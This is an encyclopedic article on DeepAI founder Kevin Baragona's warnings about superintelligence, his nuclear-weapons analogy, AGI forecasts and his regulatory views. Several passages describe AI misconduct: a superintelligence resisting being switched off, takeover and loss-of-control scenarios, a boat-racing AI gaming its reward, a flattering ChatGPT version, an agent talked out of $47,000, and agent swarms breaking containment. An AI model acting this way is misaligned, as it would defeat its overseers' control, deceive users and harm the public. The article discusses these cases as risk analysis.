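# Kevin Baragona of DeepAI on superintelligence as an existential threat

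## Kevin Baragona, DeepAI and the interviews of 2023

Kevin Baragona is a software engineer and the founder and chief executive of DeepAI, a small San Francisco company whose website generates images, text, video and music from text prompts. In 2023, while continuing to run DeepAI, he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful models. In interviews that year he described AI smarter than people as a likely threat to humanity, and he has called AI "the nuclear weapons of software".

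The main sources for Baragona's views are short press interviews, in which reporters chose the quotations and usually left out the questions.

### DeepAI since 2016

Baragona was working as a software engineer when he started DeepAI in 2016, according to Fox News, which interviewed him in June 2023. Employbl, a directory of employers, lists 2017 as the founding year, a staff of five to ten people, and Peter Griggs as a second founder. Most press pieces call Baragona simply the founder.

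Accounts differ slightly on what the site did at first. Creative Bloq's *"Please stop me," says AI art generator founder*, an interview from soon after the open letter, describes the 2016 site as a portal for AI news. On its current home page, DeepAI says it began in "late 2016" with a text-to-image generator that ran in a web browser. In HostingAdvice's *How a Personal Project Turned Into Accessible Text, Image, and Video AI*, which DeepAI's press list dates to July 2024, Baragona recalled that for the first couple of years the company was "effectively a collection of deep learning-based tools for developers". (Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data.) The three versions are compatible if the site mixed news with tools, and in 2023 it still hosted a large collection of research papers and a glossary of AI terms.

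DeepAI's main claim to a place in AI history is that it was the first company to offer text-to-image generation online. It made the claim in an April 2023 press release (DeepAI, 2023), and California Newswire carried a text in which DeepAI "was the first company to offer an online AI text-to-image generator". Two months later, Fox News printed almost the same words as fact. Baragona has sometimes been more careful, telling HostingAdvice that DeepAI was first "as far as we know". The claim may well be true, but all of these statements come from the company and there is no independent support for it. The claim is also limited to putting a tool online for the public, as academic researchers had already built systems that generated images from captions.

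Those systems were crude. The usual design in 2016 paired two neural networks and trained them against each other. One generated images from captions, the other learned to distinguish them from real photographs with matching captions, and each improved in response to the other. The published images were between 64 and 256 pixels on a side, and the systems worked best when the training pictures all showed one kind of thing, such as birds or flowers. A request for a small yellow bird with black wings could produce something recognisable, but scenes with several objects usually came out as a smear of plausible colours. Nobody would have taken such pictures as evidence of anything, which helps to explain why the founder of an image generator could spend years in the business without alarm.

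DeepAI then launched Zendo, a computer vision tool, or software that recognises what is in an image. Product Hunt's *Zendo* (2022), a launch notice from January of that year, describes a service that learned a recognition task from a handful of pictures labelled by the customer, then labelled the rest. Employbl's profile gives the "ultimate goal" for Zendo as "a more generally intelligent agent" that anyone could use. Zendo has since disappeared from DeepAI's list of products. In an undated newsletter, DeepAI called itself an "experimental AI product lab" and said it had kept only its most useful and best-loved tools.

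DeepAI still does computer vision as contract work, offering custom systems to governments, nonprofits and research organisations. It lists past projects such as counting palm trees across the United Arab Emirates from more than 2.4 million satellite images and monitoring wildlife from camera traps in African reserves.

DeepAI's main business is now a consumer site. In a May 2025 press release, the company announced video and music generators, live voice chat and a partnership with Wolfram Research to improve the chatbot's mathematics (DeepAI, 2025). By September 2026 the site also offered a photo editor, a detector for AI-made images, an "AI humanizer" and a mobile app. Developers can use many of the site's functions in their own programs through application programming interfaces (APIs). Basic use is free and needs no account, and a Pro subscription costs $9.99 a month.

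It is hard to tell how many people use DeepAI, because the two sources that report its growth don't give absolute numbers. The April 2023 press release reported tenfold growth in users over one year, and HostingAdvice later reported fifteenfold growth from 2017 to 2023. If both figures count the same thing, the site grew by only about half in its first five years or so and then tenfold in about a year, which is possible given what happened to AI in 2022.

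On its home page, DeepAI makes the bolder claim that it answers questions for "more than 5% of Americans", which would be about 17 million people. A directory of AI tools, in its entry *DeepAI*, estimated that the site had 7 million unique visitors worldwide in December 2025, who made 14.3 million visits. Such estimates are rough and may miss people who use the app. Still, the company's figure looks much more like a count of everyone who has ever used the service than a count of regular users. Either way, DeepAI is a tiny company with many users, and it does not compete with the laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

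### The spring of 2023

Baragona's warnings date from a few months of rapid chatbot releases. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it passed 100 million monthly users within two months, according to AllSides' *Three ways to regulate AI right now before it's too late* (2023). On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Google released Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, a week later.

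Later in March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the pause letter, an open letter that Baragona signed. It called for at least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it that month, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A separate one-sentence statement on 30 May listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

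Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential threat is a danger that could kill all people or permanently end human control of the future. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* defined AGI more broadly, as AI that "can match or exceed human-level performance at a wide variety of tasks", which would include superintelligence.

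Baragona's own wording is even looser. He speaks of AI becoming "smarter than us" or "smarter than humans" without saying by how much or at what. That could mean an AGI slightly better than a capable person or a superintelligence, and the difference matters a good deal to how dangerous the AI would be.

In the spring of 2023, Baragona told Creative Bloq, "I wasn't worried about AI at all until a year ago," and attributed the change to "exponential progress". That places the start of his worry in about the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. The fast progress then was in image generation, his own business, and OpenAI announced its image model DALL-E 2 that April. Competitors' image generators may therefore have alarmed him before chatbots did, though he doesn't say so.

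### The record of interviews

Most of the 2023 record of Baragona's remarks comes from Creative Bloq, Fox News and four other outlets. The Indian Express had him on its weekly technology podcast, "Our Own Devices". Erie News Now, a local news outlet in Pennsylvania, ran a few of his remarks. Digital Nation, an Australian publication, interviewed him for iTnews' *DeepAI founder on the risks of artificial intelligence*. The newsletter Brainbox based its article *AI doomerism* on a conversation with him.

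| Date | Outlet | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023, after the pause letter | Creative Bloq | Article with many quotations |
| 1 May 2023 | The Indian Express | Podcast of about a quarter of an hour |
| 31 May 2023 | Erie News Now | Short news item |
| 3 June 2023 | Fox News | Article mixing quotation and paraphrase |
| May 2023 or later | iTnews | Article with long quotations |
| Mid-2023 | *AI doomerism* | Newsletter essay with three quoted passages |

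The dates for the podcast and the Erie item come from DeepAI's press list. The iTnews date is an inference from Baragona's mention of "these congressional hearings", because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee in mid-May.

Of these six, only *AI doomerism* quotes Baragona calling AI a threat to humanity. He told its writer, "I consider myself an AI doomer", a doomer being someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. He added that a technology smarter than people is "quite likely to be a natural threat to humanity". He ended the passage with "I fully agree with that", so he was probably responding to a claim the interviewer had put to him, though the essay doesn't print the question. This makes the passage slightly weaker evidence of how he would describe the danger unprompted, but it is hard to read his agreement as insincere.

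Baragona sounded more divided in a longer Fox News article. He called himself "a little bit conflicted" and compared AI with the smartphone and the internet as a source of wealth and creativity, but added that it "may be too powerful and too disruptive". The reporter paraphrased him as listing three major risks: upheaval across society, large job losses, and computers smarter than humans. The article doesn't show which of these worried him most, or whether he thought the last could be fatal. He stressed how little anyone knew, including insiders: "It's a tidal wave even for insiders." He advised the public to learn what AI can already do and what it may do later.

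Baragona sounded more anxious in his interview with Creative Bloq. "Someone should stop the AI industry," he said, and he described lying awake over what he and others were building. He also argued that AI would make creativity very cheap, as Google had done with information, and that the world would then have far more of it, in science and invention as well as art. His most specific worry in the interview was that people would no longer be able to tell real images from fake ones online. DeepAI's own generator posed little such danger at the time. The interviewer judged it nowhere near DALL-E 2 or Midjourney, and its pictures lacked photorealism, which Baragona said was users' most common request.

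The other two articles cover smaller harms and don't mention smarter-than-human AI. In Erie, he said that AI could use one photograph of a person to find potentially every other picture of them on the internet, and that governments and some private companies already had the technology. He talked to Digital Nation about jobs, regulation and deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, images or video that pass for a real person. He said programmers, artists, writers and people in finance were "all being affected all at once", and that he was worried too. He also expected an economic boom as large as the one that followed the internet, and probably larger.

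Baragona can consistently think that AI will probably enrich people and might also destroy them, and reporters for a design magazine and a local newsroom will naturally ask about different things. But a reader would take him for a cautious optimist from the Digital Nation interview alone, though not from *AI doomerism* alone.

The podcast is the piece most likely to contain a fuller answer, because Baragona was host Nandagopal Rajan's only guest. According to the published description, they discuss whether computers can "think and emote like humans" and why people need to be careful with AI. The chapter list starts with DeepAI and whether its free model can last, moves through the speed of AI development and technologies from Star Trek, and reaches safety about seven minutes in. Three chapters follow on deploying AI safely and ethically, companies regulating AI, and AI causing real-world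 problems, running for 4 minutes and 40 seconds in total. No chapter title mentions extinction, superintelligence or nuclear weapons. Titles are a poor guide to what someone said, so the podcast is evidence only of the subjects discussed.

Unite.AI, a news site about AI, has interviewed him too. He is not known to have appeared on a podcast about AI risk, where a host might have pressed him on how the catastrophe would happen.

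DeepAI's press list makes Baragona's interview record look longer than it is. One entry is a June 2023 Fox News article built on an interview with Andres Sawicki, a University of Miami law professor who opposed a new federal agency for AI. Baragona appears in one sentence, which repeats what he had told Fox News days earlier.

### After 2023

His later comments are fewer and calmer. In the HostingAdvice interview he talked mostly about products, and when asked why it mattered that the public had such tools, he said, "I would say it's something people want more than need." Looking further ahead, he predicted that natural-sounding AI personalities would enter society quickly, and that people would face questions such as "Do they have souls? Should they have rights?" sooner than they expect. He called the likely effects "utterly transformative" and very hard to predict. He had also stressed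 unpredictability in 2023, but this time he did not mention a threat to humanity.

Two more comments appear as summaries on his profile at Qwoted, a service that links journalists with expert sources. One is about AI operating systems, software that would tie a business's AI tools together. Baragona thought an open system could cut costs by integrating those tools, and warned of "premium prices" if a few companies controlled it. He predicted that adaptable companies would thrive, and drew a parallel with the impact of Android, Google's operating system for phones. The other comment is about decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and brokers. He cited a case in which someone manipulated an AI system into giving up $47,000 in the cryptocurrency ether, and recommended extra authentication and human review of risky transactions. The profile doesn't date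 either comment, but the sum matches a public contest of November 2024 in which a player talked an AI agent called Freysa out of its prize fund, so the second comment probably dates from then or later.

The danger in that second case comes from AI that is too easily fooled, which is almost the reverse of the danger he described to Brainbox. In his known comments from 2024 onwards, Baragona neither repeats nor withdraws the warning about smarter-than-human AI.

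## Why he compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons

Baragona explains his phrase "the nuclear weapons of software" by pointing to competition rather than destructive power. In his interview with Unite.AI, he argued that developers are racing one another and that the race leads to AI that surpasses people on all fronts. He said that nobody knows how to control such an AI, and that even if it never revolted, people might be outperformed and sidelined. "On all fronts" is the closest he comes to describing superintelligence in the strict sense.

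### From a race to a loss of control

OpenAI and Google released GPT-4 and Bard a week apart, and few would dispute that there is a race. The race explains why companies move fast, but Baragona's case for AI that beats people at everything also depends on the methods continuing to work as companies spend more on them. His evidence is the trend. He told Fox News that AI was already as good as humans "in a whole bunch of areas", or would be soon.

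Many researchers doubted that the trend would go so far. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey is old for this field. It is also weaker evidence against Baragona's view than it seems, because companies in a race have a reason to look for new methods as well as scale up the old ones.

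The comparison depends mostly on the claim that nobody knows how to control such an AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the reasoning behind this claim on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He said modern AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Engineers write the training process, which uses huge amounts of data to adjust a model until its outputs score well, but they don't write the resulting behaviour. When a model does something unwanted, they have no line of code to correct. Soares's example is a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. He said OpenAI instructed it to stop, and this largely failed. He leaves out that OpenAI also withdrew the update, which dealt with the immediate problem but doesn't show that the company could repair the new version.

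Soares also argues that the good behaviour of today's models is little evidence that they share their makers' aims. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat, which kept them well fed, but their descendants invented junk food. An observer could not have told whether those ancestors cared about health or only about sweetness, because both would have led to the same meals. Similarly, a model would look helpful now whether it shared its makers' aims or had other drives that happened to overlap with them in training. The analogy is loose, since evolution had no engineers who could inspect and retrain the result, but it explains how a company could seem to be in control until its AI became much more capable.

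Neural networks may be getting easier to inspect. In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in a 26,000-word post that they are more legible than researchers had thought. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes one of his examples, a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. Cammarata found that it was detecting a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Paul Christiano, who heads the center and sits on OpenAI's board, discussed control with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to the summary that opens Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.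 Baragona's premise was therefore still roughly right in late 2026, but it describes a gap in knowledge that someone may yet fill. Christiano hopes that AIs will help find the solution.

### Unemployment, takeover and obsolescence

Baragona runs together three dangers: mass job loss, loss of control, and people becoming obsolete. Only some of this is existential.

His fear about jobs is mainly about timing. He told both Digital Nation and Fox News that AI was affecting many kinds of work at once. Earlier machines usually displaced one trade at a time, and workers could look for jobs in another. If AI takes over most kinds of office work within a few years, displaced workers will have fewer other jobs to turn to. That could be a disaster for many millions of people, but job loss alone is not an existential threat, because a country with mass unemployment still has voters and courts and can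 tax those who profit or change course.

One danger is losing control of a superintelligence. Soares argues that if it used the world's resources for its own ends and didn't care about people, they would tend to die as a side effect, even if it didn't hate anybody.

Obsolescence is harder to classify. The pause letter groups it with takeover in a question about whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". But being outperformed is not an existential threat in itself. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still run chess. Obsolescence is more worrying when people hand over decisions as well as tasks. A company might let an AI choose its suppliers because its rivals save money that way, then let it choose whom to hire. A ministry might let one draft its rules. Each step is voluntary, but anyone who reverses it falls behind.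 If this continued until people had permanently lost any real say, it would be existential even without a revolt by the machines. It would not be existential if people merely retired in comfort and could still overrule them.

Job loss also matters because governments depend on their citizens for taxes and labour, which is one reason to listen to them. If AI supplied both, governments would have less reason to listen.

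### How far the comparison holds

The race to build superintelligence is a good basis for comparing it to nuclear weapons. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared Germany would build one first. It continued the work even after Allied intelligence had established, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Baragona is describing the same kind of pressure, and he has also talked about an arms race when asked about China.

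In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) adapt nuclear deterrence to rivalry between states over AI. They describe a situation in which a country that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. But the Soviet Union came second in the nuclear race, in 1949, and still got a working deterrent. A country that came second in a race to superintelligence might not get one, and the winner wouldn't either if nobody can control the superintelligence.

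Governments built the first nuclear weapons and decided when to use them, whereas private companies build frontier models. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) imagines a 1945 in which a fast-food and weapons company owns the atomic bomb and offers President Truman one with a kill switch that disarms it over cities. Torenberg wrote it during a dispute in which Anthropic was reluctant to give the US government unrestricted use of its AI, and he sides with the government. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, but his basic point about ownership is correct. It weakens Baragona's analogy on the race itself, because a government can enforce rules on companies racing in its own country, and nobody could do that for the superpowers.

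**Whether it can harm its maker.** A warhead can go off by accident, but it has no aims. Baragona's argument depends on superintelligence having them, so in this respect the comparison understates his fear. There are already small examples involving AI agents well short of superintelligence. According to Newsroom America, swarms of agents built by leading companies broke containment during the summer of 2026 and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge.

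A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large industrial plants to make and which inspectors can account for by the kilogram. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which come from very few manufacturers and which companies gather in enormous data centres to train frontier models. Governments can monitor these too. But physics sets the minimum amount of uranium in a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. At a panel reported by Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated while frontier training needs a giant data centre, but it would become more accurate if a few racks of chips were enough.

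A trained model is easier to copy than a nuclear bomb, which requires more fissile material each time. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and even a trillion of them fit on an ordinary hard drive. A thief would still need chips to run it, and many chips to run many copies. Christiano told Patel that security at frontier laboratories is too weak, and that if one of them held back a very powerful system for safety reasons, there was a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen.

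Nuclear reactors, which supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, are separate machines from warheads, and a country can have one without the other. The same AI model, however, may tutor a child and help a criminal break into a bank. Baragona expects AI to make people richer and more creative, so banning it would give up far more than anyone gave up by not having a bomb.

On most of these points, AI looks harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Chips are the main exception, but controlling them helps only until someone copies the finished model.

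### Objections to the comparison

A Brookings article argues that the fear is misplaced because AI models, even superintelligent ones, are tools that have no purposes of their own and do only what people tell them to do. If so, a superintelligence is no more likely to turn on its owner than a bomb is. But the article also concedes most of what Baragona needs for his argument. An AI can be a tool and still be dangerous if a developer specifies its task badly, as when an AI in a boat-racing game learned to collect points by going in circles and never finished the race. A superintelligence with a badly specified task would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it could not complete the task if they did.

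The article's other defence is that there is plenty of time. In July 2025 it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. That claim is now out of date. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Even so, it is now hard to argue that general intelligence is remote.

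A better objection, which Torenberg raises, is that even if the analogy holds, nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without destroying humanity. He adds that this doesn't show that humanity would also survive AI, or even that it is safe from nuclear weapons. Zweibelson (2026), in *The Future of War and the Arrival of Techno-Eschatology*, goes further, arguing that AGI exceeds the nuclear precedents and that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain it.

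That reply seems right for an AI out of control. Deterrence works by threatening whoever gives the order to fire, and the 80-year record depends on leaders who command their weapons and fear retaliation. Threatening a laboratory would not deter an AI that the laboratory no longer controlled. The nuclear record is more relevant, and more reassuring, if the AI obeys a government. It is less relevant to the terrorists and criminals whom Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind when they warn about the spread of AI hackers and virologists, because such people may have little to lose.

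### His forecast and the evidence of 2026

In 2023 Baragona guessed that AGI was 5 to 10 years away, which means 2028 to 2033. That was an ordinary guess for someone in the industry. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, reported in May that experts' estimates ranged from a few years to a few decades. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was at the short end of that range.

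| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What he expected | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Baragona | 2023 | AGI in 5 to 10 years | 2028–2033 |
| Demis Hassabis | March 2025 | AGI in 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | 2027 or earlier |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation, median estimate | 2040 |

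Hassabis gave the same range as Baragona nearly two years later, in SAN's *AI matching human intelligence 'five to ten years away'*. By May 2026 he was talking of four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The October figure comes from Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, who notes that outlets disagree about his earlier estimates. Still, his estimates have fairly clearly shortened, and are now at the early end of Baragona's range. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, made his forecast on 25 November, as Digg reported, and called it provisional.

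Erdil, a researcher at DeepMind, is the main sceptic here. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI would set off runaway progress in AI research within three years. He has also changed his view since April 2025, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was about three decades away.

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. "Minimal AGI" is a low bar, while Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Full automation is a higher bar still, because an AI could match people intellectually before it had replaced them in the economy. Baragona didn't define AGI, so his forecast could come true in 2028 by one standard but not by another.

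Measurements are a better guide than opinions. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. A working year is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. If the trend held, models would reach that length in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

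Measurement error affects that date less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At METR's pace, that would move the date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

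A more serious question is whether the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80% of the time, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the lag were fixed, it would delay the projection by about a year and a half, to spring 2030, still within Baragona's range. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the delay could be much longer.

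METR's own results suggest a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore complete a year-long programming task and still fall short of AGI. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders had expected it to be slightly faster. On balance, Baragona's range looks reasonable, and its early end looks more likely than it did in 2023.

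In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's Anthropic assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

None of these forecasts or measurements shows whether people could control the resulting AI. A model might finish a 27-hour task whether or not it shared its makers' aims. Erdil and his opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, disagreed about how well powerful AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Agreeing on a date would not have settled that, though an earlier date would leave less time to solve the problem. Christiano estimates the timing and the danger separately. He puts the chance of superintelligence within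 a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, or well above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without serious precautions.

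## His positions on a pause and on regulation

In 2023 Baragona supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, but he argued against regulating AI as such. The pause fits his warning about smarter-than-human AI much better than his other policy positions do.

### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, has 31,810 signatures. It proposed a halt of at least six months to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The halt had to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

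Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted measures that would outlast the pause, including dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, public funding for safety research and liability for harm caused by AI.

The requested pause would not have affected most of the industry. Companies could have kept selling their existing products, and researchers could have continued any work below the GPT-4 level. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was addressing "a very small pool of actors", which did not include DeepAI. iTnews was therefore wrong to describe a six-month pause "on all AI".

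There was no agreed way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested measuring the computation used in training, so that a pause would cover training runs above some threshold. That would have worked well enough for six months, but not for years, because algorithms keep improving.

The usual objection to a pause was that other countries, above all China, would keep working and catch up. When asked about China, Baragona talked about an arms race, which describes the problem but doesn't solve it. The institute replied that nobody wins by building an AI they can't control, and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The timing argument holds only for a short pause, and the institute conceded in the same FAQ that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to put them in place would give rivals time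 to catch up. Such a pause would need an agreement with China, or good reason to think that China was equally afraid of losing control.

### Why he signed, and what he thought it achieved

Baragona's worries at the time closely match the letter, whose main complaint is the race he described to Unite.AI. In such a race, a company that stops alone falls behind, so even a developer who fears the outcome has reason to keep going until someone stops everybody at once. The institute thought many laboratory leaders were in this position. Baragona's plea to Creative Bloq for someone to stop the industry also fits this reasoning.

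Baragona didn't expect the pause to happen. He told Digital Nation that the letter was "a symbolic move, but it got people thinking in the right direction", and he pointed to the congressional hearings as a sign of its impact. He was right about the pause, since no leading laboratory stopped. The hearings are weaker evidence of the letter's impact, because ChatGPT was already so popular that Congress would probably have taken an interest anyway.

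Baragona also suggested that the letter had helped bring about $140 million for a new department to oversee AI under Vice President Kamala Harris. The sum is right, but the money was for research, and the White House announced no new department and gave nobody new powers over AI companies. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), a fact sheet of 4 May, the White House said that the National Science Foundation (NSF) would use the money to launch seven research institutes. Harris's role was to meet the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that day.

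The institutes' subjects include cybersecurity, climate-smart farming, the brain, disaster management and speech screening for children, according to NSF. TRAILS, led by the University of Maryland, is the closest to the letter's concerns. It studies whether people can trust AI and which policies would keep it trustworthy. Each institute gets up to $20 million over five years, according to TRAILS's *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, and these grants make up the full $140 million.

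The letter cannot have caused much of this. NSF had announced one of the seven institutes in January 2023, two months before the letter, and had funded its first round of institutes in 2020. Baragona may have conflated the research money with Harris's new role, which Fox News called "AI czar".

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much stronger statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Such a ban would suit Baragona's warning better than a six-month pause, because it would last until the problem was solved instead of ending on a fixed date. His known comments don't mention the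 statement, so it is unclear whether he supports it.

### Enforcement against specific harms

Baragona set out his policy most clearly in the Digital Nation interview. He wanted governments to concentrate on "strictly enforcing against specific harms" and to let the technology develop as freely as possible, so that society could benefit. The main alternative to this harm-based enforcement is prior approval, under which a company may not train or release a model until a regulator approves it.

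His example was deepfakes. He said that governments should treat their use against politicians as "a major crime", and that deepfakes "should eventually be criminalised". The reporter also paraphrased him as saying that they should not exist at all, a broader policy. A law against tricking people about who is speaking would allow an obvious parody, or a film dubbed in an actor's cloned voice with the actor's consent, while a complete ban would prohibit both. Baragona seems to have been worried about deception, so he probably meant something like the narrower law.

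His low opinion of politicians helps explain the policy, since someone with so little faith in lawmakers might well prefer a few plain prohibitions to a regulator with wide discretion. He said that the United States didn't have the right leaders to regulate AI properly, and that the two parties seemed unable to work together on anything meaningful, let alone anything so complex. When Fox News asked whether he had confidence in Washington, he replied, "Well, they put Kamala Harris in charge, so not really," although he had counted her supposed department among the letter's achievements. He didn't oppose all regulation, though, and told Fox News that it could help reduce the risk.

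This policy still fits awkwardly with the pause letter. A pause restricts development before it has harmed anyone, and the institute also wanted new regulators. Baragona may have seen the pause as a single exception, with free development afterwards. Signing also did not commit him to every demand. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with a few experts, other signatories had no part in drafting it, and, according to the FAQ, some of them disagreed with parts of it.

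### A deepfake and a loss of control

Suppose that three days before an election, someone releases a fake recording of a candidate admitting to bribery. Harm-based enforcement would handle this case tolerably well. Police would have to trace the file, and prosecutors would have to prove who made it and that they meant to deceive. They might fail, particularly if the culprit lived abroad, and a conviction a year later wouldn't change the election result. But the candidate could deny the recording at once, a prison sentence would help deter other forgers, and Congress could strengthen the law if it proved too weak. Prior approval of frontier models would add little, since older and cheaper models can already fake a voice.

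Suppose a laboratory loses control of a superintelligence, which takes over and leaves everyone dead or powerless. There would be no court to try the laboratory, there might be nobody to bring a case, and Congress couldn't learn from the mistake. The law would therefore help only if the prospect of punishment had made the laboratory more careful beforehand.

It might have done, since companies respond to penalties they expect. Senators from both parties have used this argument for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The law professor Gabriel Weil has developed it furthest. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that liability directly addresses the core problem with frontier AI, which is that developers create risks for other people. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan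 Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until Congress passes proper regulation.

But Weil doesn't think existing law is adequate. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that victims must prove negligence and that the law greatly limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. He would prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care. The law already applies strict liability to some dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

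Even strict liability falls short when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for, and Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI is of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use when weighing safety rules, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $80 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, which it might accept for a profitable model. Its owners would also risk death, but they would face that risk without any liability law.

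Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe in smaller cases, since a catastrophe itself could leave no courts to hear a case. Suppose an AI agent escapes and does $100 million of damage, and a court finds that releasing it also carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. If only one such release in ten leads to a lawsuit, the punitive damages would have to be $10 billion for the company to face the full expected cost when deciding whether to release an agent.

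He would also require developers to carry liability insurance that scales with how dangerous their models could be, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer could then stop a release by refusing cover, so this requirement would work much like prior approval by a private company. The scheme goes well beyond what Baragona proposed, because he spoke of specific harms and most of the $10 billion would punish a risk that never came about.

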